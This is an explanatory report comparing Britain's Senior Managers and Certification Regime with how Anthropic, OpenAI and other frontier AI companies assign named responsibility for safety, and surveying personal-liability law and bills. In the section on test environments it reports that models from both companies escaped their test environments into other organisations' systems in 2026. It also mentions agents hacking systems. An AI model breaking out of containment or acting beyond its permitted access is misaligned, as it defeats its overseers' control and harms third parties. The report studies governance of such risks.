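# Named individual responsibility for safety inside frontier AI companies

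## How British finance regulation makes named managers answerable

Under named individual responsibility, a firm must record which senior person answers for each part of its business, and a regulator can penalise that person, as well as the firm, for a failure the person should have prevented. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has applied this approach to banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Anyone who wants named people to answer for safety at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, will probably cite the regime, so it helps to know how it works and how well it has done.

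Two regulators run the system, and a large bank answers to both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) monitors how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### Why Parliament wanted names

The regime grew out of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which reported in 2013. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability for failures around the 2008 financial crisis by pleading ignorance or blaming collective decisions. If a committee of twelve approves a product, each member can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs, and the executive above them can say that nobody passed on the warnings. The Commission wanted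 to keep boards and delegation but make individuals responsible for decisions, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The wider aim was to change how banks behaved. Every witness agreed that bank culture had to change, according to Hickman (2022) in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*.

Britain already had a system for vetting individuals, the Approved Persons Regime. Its critics thought it made regulators approve far too many people, which distracted them from the few who took the big decisions. Nearly 14,800 individuals at banks and insurers held approvals of the kind the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later took over. By 2020 the PRA counted about 7,850 senior management functions, and some people held more than one.

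### The parts of the regime

A firm that wants to appoint a senior manager must first make sure the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning competent, qualified and honest enough for the post, and then apply to the regulator for approval. Senior managers include chief executives, heads of finance and operations, and some non-executives, such as the chairs of the board and of its audit and risk committees. The regulators review the papers and interview a minority of candidates, around 5% in the PRA's case. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected one. Firms can withdraw an application before the regulator decides, so the lack of rejections is a poor measure of how many candidates the process turned away.

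Each senior manager must have a statement of responsibilities, a document filed with the regulator that sets out what that person answers for. Some responsibilities come with the job. The chief finance officer answers for the firm's financial resources, and the chief operations officer answers for its internal operations and technology. Others, including whistleblowing, outsourcing and the firm's culture, belong to no obvious post, and the firm must assign each of them to someone.

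The firm also draws up a management responsibilities map, which combines the individual statements with the reporting lines. Its main use is to expose areas nobody is responsible for. The banking trade body UK Finance, in *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime*, calls the maps "immensely useful" and thinks revealing these gaps matters more than revealing areas where two people share responsibility.

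Two sets of legal obligations support the paperwork, the duty of responsibility (discussed below) and the conduct rules. The conduct rules require nearly all staff to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation. They must take reasonable steps when they delegate, and disclose any information the regulators would reasonably expect.

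The regime also covers a larger group below the senior managers whose mistakes could do serious harm. Their employer, rather than the regulators, certifies them as fit and proper every year, which is the "certification" in the regime's name. Firms must exchange references covering the previous six years, so that people cannot hide a bad record when they change jobs. Separate pay rules let banks withhold or claw back bonuses.

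### What the regulator has to prove

The duty of responsibility is in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, under the heading *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*. To find a manager guilty of misconduct under it, the regulator must establish all of the following:

1. The person was at the time a senior manager of the firm, with regulatory approval for that function.
2. The firm broke a relevant regulatory requirement, or was continuing to break one.
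3. The manager was then responsible for managing activities in which the breach occurred.
4. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or to stop it.

However careless a manager was, the regulator has no case under this duty unless the firm committed a breach, so the duty depends on rules that bind the firm. A person can also commit misconduct under section 66A by breaking a conduct rule or by being "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach, and each of these has its own test.

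The fourth element matters most, and the Act does not define it further. The PRA may consider the size and complexity of the firm, and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly. For the conduct rules, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points to the FCA's emphasis on "personal culpability", which depends on whether a person's conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard. Banks' own use of AI is making this test harder to apply.

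Parliament first wrote the duty so that managers bore the burden of proof. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2016) as it stood on 7 March 2016, the day the regime opened for banks, a manager was guilty of misconduct if the firm had broken a rule in their area, unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Within months Parliament changed the Act so that the regulator had to prove the manager had not taken those steps. Ministers defended the change mainly by arguing that a presumption of guilt would be disproportionate once the regime was extended, as they planned, from banks to all financial services firms, including small ones. Opponents of the presumption had also objected on principle to making people prove their innocence. The wording of the Act fits the ministers' explanation, because the early text covered managers of a "relevant authorised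 person", broadly a bank, and today's text covers those of any authorised firm.

The change matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody can reconstruct what a manager knew and did, that now weakens the regulator's case, whereas under the original clause it would have weakened the manager's. Managers still have good reason to keep records, and some firms told the PRA that uncertainty about how much to document was making people more cautious.

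### Doing, answering and being liable

An invented example shows the difference between four things that people often confuse. Suppose FCA rules require a bank to answer customers' complaints within eight weeks. Priya, an analyst, maintains the software that sorts incoming complaints. Daniel is a senior manager whose statement of responsibilities includes complaints handling. Priya makes an error in an update, and three thousand complaints go unread for four months.

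Priya was assigned the task, but Daniel answers for it. He must explain to the board and the regulator what happened and put it right, although he never touched the software. The eight-week rule binds the bank, which broke it and is therefore liable. Daniel's personal liability depends on whether he took reasonable steps. If he had a weekly count of unanswered complaints, looked at it, and acted when it changed, he probably did, and the regulator has no case against him under the duty of responsibility. If he had stopped the weekly count to save money and ignored two warnings from branch staff, the regulator may well have a case. Priya is not a senior manager, so she is subject to the general rule on skill and care but not to the duty of responsibility.

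The regime therefore does not make Daniel a guarantor. He can answer for a failure and owe nothing for it personally.

### Has it changed behaviour?

The fullest evidence comes from the PRA's own evaluation between 2019 and 2020. The PRA reviewed regulatory data, surveyed its supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and sent a voluntary questionnaire to a cross-section of 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. The evaluation did not cover the many smaller firms that only the FCA regulates.

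Among the senior managers who responded, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, as did 96% of the units that run the regime inside firms. 83% of senior managers reported a positive change in themselves and their immediate colleagues. About 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. However, half the firms thought it had made the industry more averse to risk.

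The main weakness of this survey seems to be that firms were telling their own supervisor what they thought of its flagship policy, and the PRA itself advises caution for that reason. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions under PRA supervision, but this seems less serious, since 120 replies out of 140 is a good response. More specific answers deserve more trust than the headline figures. For example, firms specifically said the regime had improved handovers between senior staff, which makes sense because a new manager about to take responsibility for an area wants to know what is wrong with it.

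The evaluation also drew on a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked bank employees whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose modestly, from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, but the survey's population was widening over those years and banks were also changing for other reasons. The data on pay were weaker evidence for the regime. Firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the SM&CR had added anything to existing rules on pay.

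Later evidence is mostly opinion gathered in consultations. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that respondents to a 2023 discussion paper broadly agreed that the regime is effective. None of these consultations compares managers under the regime with similar managers outside it. People working under the regime seem to believe it changed how they work, but nobody appears to have measured whether it prevented failures.

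### Few cases, much paper

Enforcement has been sparse. Between January 2016 and the 2020 evaluation, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals. Sixteen were still open at that point, and one further matter was before a tribunal. Because investigations take years, the cases completed by then mostly concerned standards older than the SM&CR. That count excludes the FCA's investigations and later cases, such as the PRA's action against a former executive of TSB bank after a failed IT migration. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of 16 conduct-rule disciplinary cases against senior managers, a number the PRA called modest.

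The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly for supervision and keeps enforcement in reserve. After important meetings, it increasingly writes to firms to ask for the name of the senior manager responsible for fixing a given risk. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, told bankers in 2018 that for each priority it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". On this view, there may be few enforcement cases because managers fixed problems in time. That is reasonable, but there would also be few cases if managers had failed and the regulator had not punished them. The PRA's argument therefore depends on the evidence about managers' behaviour, which is rather soft. Supervision also needs a believable threat of enforcement, and managers have little to fear if they read the four elements above and conclude that no regulator will ever prove the last one.

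Complaints about paperwork are better supported. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that large firms carry out thousands of individual assessments a year to renew certificates, and that several respondents regard the certificate as a formality. Firms also had to refile statements of responsibilities after minor or temporary changes. Several said that the accountability rules put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans, although 83% of firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had not made any senior post harder to fill.

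Slow approval was once a common complaint, but the complaint now has less basis. According to figures the FCA published in April 2026, it decided 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98% in that time. The legal limit is three months.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators set out to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. The first phase of the reforms needed only changes to the regulators' rules. Most of it took effect on 24 April 2026 and the rest on 10 July and 1 September. The second phase needs an Act of Parliament, and the government introduced a bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *SMCR+ View* (2026). On 27 November the UK Parliament's page for the *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) showed that the bill had passed the Lords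 and was before the Commons, so it is not yet law.

The regulators opened consultations on the matching rules on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the consultations close on 22 January 2027 and the proposed rules would start in the second half of that year.

| Part of the regime | In force since 2026 | Proposed, awaiting the bill |
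|---|---|---|
| Approval of senior managers | A stand-in may serve while the regulator decides, if the firm applies within 12 weeks | For some posts the firm vets the candidate and notifies the regulator, with no prior approval |
| Statements of responsibilities | Firms have up to six months to report changes | Detailed requirements move from the Act to the regulators' rulebooks |
| Certification | Emails can replace paper certificates; overlapping certificates go | Formal certification ends for about 139,000 people |
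| Conduct rules | Clearer guidance on what firms must report | Firms report fewer disciplinary cases involving junior staff |
| Duty of responsibility | No change | No change, including for managers whom firms only notify |

The FCA expects the second phase to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. It also concedes that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm in advance. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about the switch from approval to notification for similar reasons. After ten years, the government is prepared to loosen the vetting and filing requirements, but it has kept the rule that a named manager can be sanctioned for failing to take reasonable steps. The regulator will have to rely more on that rule once it vets fewer people before they take up their roles.

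## Who is responsible for safety in frontier AI companies

No British-style regulator holds statements of responsibilities for frontier AI companies. The nearest equivalents are the companies' own safety policies and, at OpenAI, a set of promises to two American attorneys general. Anthropic comes closest to the British model because it makes the holder of one post accountable for carrying out its safety policy.

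### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles catastrophic risk through a policy that it describes as voluntary. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. The RSO has six listed duties:

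1. Propose updates to the policy when it needs them.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee the policy's implementation, including whether it gets enough resources.
5. Receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy.
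6. Make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The second and fourth duties matter most, because someone who must approve a launch has some power to stop it, and someone who is responsible for resources cannot easily claim later that the safety team was too small.

The RSO shares final decisions on risk with the chief executive. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers its models pose and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no shares in Anthropic, which the company set up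 to choose some of its directors. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO, and no rule on who appoints or removes the RSO. Since the RSO is an employee, the chief executive would probably have more power in a disagreement.

Approval from the chief executive and the RSO is not enough if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a risky model. This is the argument that rival models pose much the same risk anyway. The board and the Trust must then approve the report too. The extra approval seems well placed, because a company under commercial pressure can easily believe that "someone else would do it anyway". But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and in practice that will probably be the chief executive and the RSO.

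In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is redacted so heavily that readers could not judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the redactions are that heavy.

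Anthropic staff can report possible breaches, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not they were justified. In March, Anthropic (2026) published an expanded version of its separate policy on such reports, which lets employees ask informally about a possible breach before making a formal complaint.

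The policy does not name the RSO. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A co-founder is harder to ignore or push out than an ordinary compliance manager. But a chief science officer who serves as RSO has to judge the risks of research they also lead.

### OpenAI's committee and advisers

OpenAI has no equivalent of the RSO and divides the work among several bodies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. One person therefore makes the final decision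 inside the company, but outsiders cannot tell who made it for a particular model.

The committee's powers rest on more than company policy. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, checked OpenAI's compliance with them in September. These are the terms that bear most on responsibility for safety:

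- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the corporation to reduce risks, if necessary by halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the corporation's board meetings.
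- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said its requests for more information had also held up other releases, and he reported no pushback. This testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than the wording of any policy. But OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed or why, and the lack of pushback means the committee's power has not been tested against a management determined to release a model.

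Below the committee it is harder to tell who does what. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of the *Preparedness Framework*. The work included modelling threats, testing capabilities and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This was the first time OpenAI had named the executive to whom this work reported, and it did so only to rebut a newspaper story. A British bank would have had to give its regulator the name of the responsible executive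 before that person started the job.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its section "Allocation of responsibility for risk management" assigns responsibility to two legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks, is responsible for complying with the EU code of practice. The framework mentions individual posts only in its rules for amendments, which allow the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel to propose changes. It does not make any of them responsible for a particular area.

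OpenAI's most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), also leaves unclear who decides whether a model passes its safety reviews. It covers three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. According to a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and the board committee oversees them. Neither role amounts to deciding whether a model passes. The advisory group does make the final decision when staff disagree about whether to publish an incident.

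### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have been vaguer still. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind left corporate governance bodies to approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and gave several internal councils as examples. Meta, in its framework from the same month, left release decisions to a leadership team without saying who was on it. xAI came closer to the British idea in its draft framework, also from February 2025. It proposed a "risk owner" for each main area of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, but did not name the owners.

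*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' published policies, concludes that most providers lack mechanisms for independent oversight of safety decisions and leave themselves discretion at key decision points.

### What governments have asked for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding about assigning responsibility than any of these policies. A company that signs its safety and security chapter commits to defining responsibilities for severe risks at all levels of the organisation and giving the people responsible adequate resources. The code separates four jobs: overseeing how the company manages the risks, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that the whole system works.

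The code also describes an arrangement that would satisfy the commitment. A board committee or other independent body provides oversight. Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research or head of product, are responsible for the risks those activities create. A different executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and must not also run research or product development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code.

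By this standard, an RSO who is also chief science officer holds two jobs that the code would keep separate. This is not necessarily a breach, since signatories may meet the commitment in another way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary for the EU, identifies the overseeing board but no executive who owns the risk. But signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks, so officials may have a fuller account of who is responsible for what than the public does.

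In the United States, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes a promise of an independent board committee. Such a committee would provide oversight, but the company would still have to decide which executive is responsible for what.

### Six responsibilities at two companies

The table lists six jobs that somebody must do at any frontier AI company and who is responsible for each, according to the policies and accounts described above.

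| Responsibility | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Two people: the chief executive and the RSO decide on development plans | Nobody |
| Isolating test environments | Nobody | Nobody |
| Internal use of a new model | Two people: the chief executive and the RSO | A group: the advisory group may check the decision and the board committee oversees it |
| Public release | Two people: the chief executive and the RSO, joined in one case by the board and the Trust | One person: the chief executive or a designated substitute, though the board committee can halt the release |
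| Security of model weights | Nobody | Nobody |
| Accuracy of safety reports | Two people: the chief executive and the RSO approve each Risk Report | Nobody; legal entities answer for compliance |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI says it protects them with encryption, logging and a requirement that several people approve access, but it does not say which executive is accountable if that protection fails. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to have an Executive Risk Council oversee its security programmes, but it called the plan non-binding, and the current policy does not mention the council.

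The blank for test environments is the most worrying, because models from both companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems in 2026. Making one person answer for everything in the policy would hide the gaps that a bank's responsibilities map is meant to expose, even though Anthropic's RSO arguably covers every row as the person responsible for implementing the whole policy.

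The entries for Anthropic also look firmer than they are. Risk Reports come out months apart, and Anthropic may start using a model internally between two of them. The next report then has to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable, which is useful but comes after the model is already in use. The first row may change for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and somebody would presumably have to sign that documentation.

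Both companies may well have assigned all six jobs internally, so a blank does not prove that nobody is in charge. Britain's regulators do not publish banks' statements of responsibilities either, but they do have them on file.

### What a bank supervisor would find missing

Anthropic can appoint its RSO, and OpenAI its head of safety, without outside approval. Anthropic's Trust approves the external reviewers of a Risk Report but has no stated say in the appointment of the RSO, who signs it off. Requiring the Trust's approval for that appointment too would be a small change, and would add at least some of the independent vetting that senior bankers go through.

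The companies' policies are also easier to change than a filed statement. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, which can include changes to the RSO's own duties, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes each version with a record of the differences, but no regulator has to approve the changes.

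If Anthropic's RSO does the job badly, the policy provides for an investigation and "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which the company chooses. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. OpenAI faces stronger consequences in California, where it risks penalties if it fails to comply with its own *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company would pay those penalties, not the executive in charge of the area that failed.

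An RSO would probably worry most about the lack of protection from dismissal. British rules for banks, separate from the SM&CR, stop management from removing the head of risk without the board's approval. Anthropic's policy has no such safeguard for the RSO, though the company promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches. If the chief executive can dismiss the RSO for saying no, the RSO may end up answering for a decision they had no real power to stop.

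A dispute at OpenAI shows why safety staff might worry. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the advisory group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. They also warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. This is only their account, and none of them held a post like the RSO's. But a committee that learns about risks from staff has reason to care whether those staff feel safe speaking openly.

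### Committees or individuals

There is a good case for leaving the largest decisions to a group. Judging whether a model is safe to release takes knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and the model's behaviour, and few people have all of it. A single officer can also be wrong, tired or too close to the people who built the model. A board committee also has more independence than an employee, because the chief executive cannot normally dismiss directors. OpenAI's committee delayed two models without any reported resistance, and a safety officer several levels down might not have been able to do the same.

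The main objection to OpenAI's committee is that its members may not be independent enough to use that standing. Not For Private Gain points out that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the board of the corporation it is supposed to control. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director it had to designate by late October. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

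The critics concede that OpenAI meets the requirement for a majority of independent directors on a narrow definition, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only director who works for the company. The overlap between the boards matters less on paper than it first appears, because directors of both must put the mission first on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" or the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. If management can classify a decision as commercial, the directors may go back to weighing shareholders' interests, and the committee may never see the decision.

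A shortage of time and staff may be a bigger problem than conflicts of interest. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This fairly describes where the researchers work, but it also suggests that the committee relies on the corporation for most of what it knows, and so could not halt a release over a problem that nobody had told it about.

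Britain's regime counts the chair of a bank's risk committee as a senior manager alongside the executives, so it doesn't require a choice between the two. Under similar rules, both Kolter and Jain would need a regulator's approval.

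## Making AI executives personally liable: existing law and proposals

No law on frontier AI lets a regulator punish an executive for failing to take reasonable steps on safety. British regulators have a similar power over senior managers at banks. Executives at AI companies can still be personally liable under more general laws, and some politicians and campaigners want laws that go further.

### Signing a false certificate

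The simplest way to make a named person responsible for safety is to require an executive to sign off on it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

California considered a similar rule for AI in SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models. The April 2024 draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required each developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowing that the statement is false, so an officer who honestly believed a poor safety assessment would not have committed it. The rule might still have helped, since people tend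 to ask questions before they sign a statement that could send them to prison.

Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, dropped the bill's perjury penalty in August 2024. The certificates became "statements of compliance" sent to the state's attorney general, and the bill no longer created new criminal liability, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied. Wiener said he had accepted several, but not all, of the changes Anthropic wanted, as TechRepublic reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

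The state laws that followed make only the company liable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. Wharton's *SB 53* explains that a company that violates the California law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds a mandatory outside audit, but it also places the duty to comply on the developer. None of the three laws seems to bring back the signed certificate.

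The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, comes slightly closer to naming individuals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before a House committee. For most breaches, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fine only the developer. An outside auditor would have to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out its safety framework, but those people would not be liable for carrying it out badly. The developer would also register three contacts, who need not have any responsibility for safety. For the largest developers, the lead assessor at the outside organisation that assesses them would have to personally sign a certification that the assessment is accurate and complete. The bill's reporting rules do not require anything similar from the developer's own executives.

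The Secretary of Commerce could order a suspension of work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke that order, or told someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. People who knew of the order and helped to break it could also face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Executives would therefore have a very strong reason to obey an order, but they would face no penalty for the careless work that made it necessary.

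The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose or report catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause targets laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The clause would probably also stop a state from reviving SB 1047's certificate.

### Holding the responsible post

American courts have occasionally convicted executives who neither committed their company's offence nor knew about it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, whom the trial court had fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Park had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem.

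Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that the company broke the law and that the officer had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation. The officer can argue in defense that they were powerless to do so. Penalties are usually light, though two executives of an egg producer each got three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

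The doctrine would suit AI safety in one respect, because an executive could not escape liability by staying ignorant. But, like the British duty of responsibility, it applies only where the company itself has broken a relevant rule. The main examples are in food, drug and environmental law, and no statute makes it an offence to develop a frontier model unsafely.

### Failing shareholders

Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit corporation and Google's parent are all Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors and officers owe them. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces.

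In January 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that officers owe this duty too, generally within their own area. Shareholders had accused the head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The case soon ended without a finding that he was liable because, after the claims against the directors failed, the shareholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide for itself whether to sue him.

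This is the existing American rule that most resembles the SM&CR. A head of security who received repeated warnings about a leaky test environment and did nothing could be in breach. But shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the officer knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. Any damages go to the company, so the rule does not compensate outsiders harmed by a model.

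### Injuring someone

Outsiders can sue executives directly. A title alone does not make an officer liable for the company's wrongs, so claimants have to show that the officer took part in them or directed them.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the chatbot company, its two founders and Google. A judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the founders were personally liable. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company and Sam Altman. They allege that Altman rushed a model's release and bypassed safety checks. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

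OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and similar harms by August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. None seems to have produced a ruling on an executive's personal liability. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault, so claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. To win against an executive, they would also need evidence of that person's role in the negligence, and settlements usually keep such evidence from the public.

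### Misleading a regulator

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a rule much closer to the one for bankers. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is responsible for the response. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Managers have a defence if they had only just taken the post or did not know that the company had named them.

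The UK's Online Safety Act covers AI companies only where they run certain services, such as a chatbot that searches the web. The named manager is liable only for what the company tells Ofcom. A separate offence covers officers whose neglect leads the company to breach some of Ofcom's orders on child safety. Neither rule covers how a company trains a model or secures its weights.

Executives have least to fear when they are careless but honest:

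| Route | Is carelessness enough? | Does it cover frontier AI safety today? |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | No, the signer must know it is false | Only through general laws on false statements |
| Responsible corporate officer | Yes | No |
| Delaware oversight duty | No, the officer must act in bad faith | Yes, in suits on the company's behalf |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Often, if the executive took part | Yes, once someone is hurt |
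| Online Safety Act | Yes | No, except for answers to Ofcom and some child-safety orders |

### Proposals for new liability

The harshest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has set rules. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that the sponsors announced the bill without releasing its full text. These penalties are for forbidden work, so they would not apply to an executive who does permitted work badly.

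Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy followed on 1 October with a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A "developer" is normally a company, so the bill would not necessarily make executives liable. Two of Hawley's earlier bills also target companies. One would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm themselves (Roll Call 2025, *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill*). The other would let people bring product liability claims against AI companies (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

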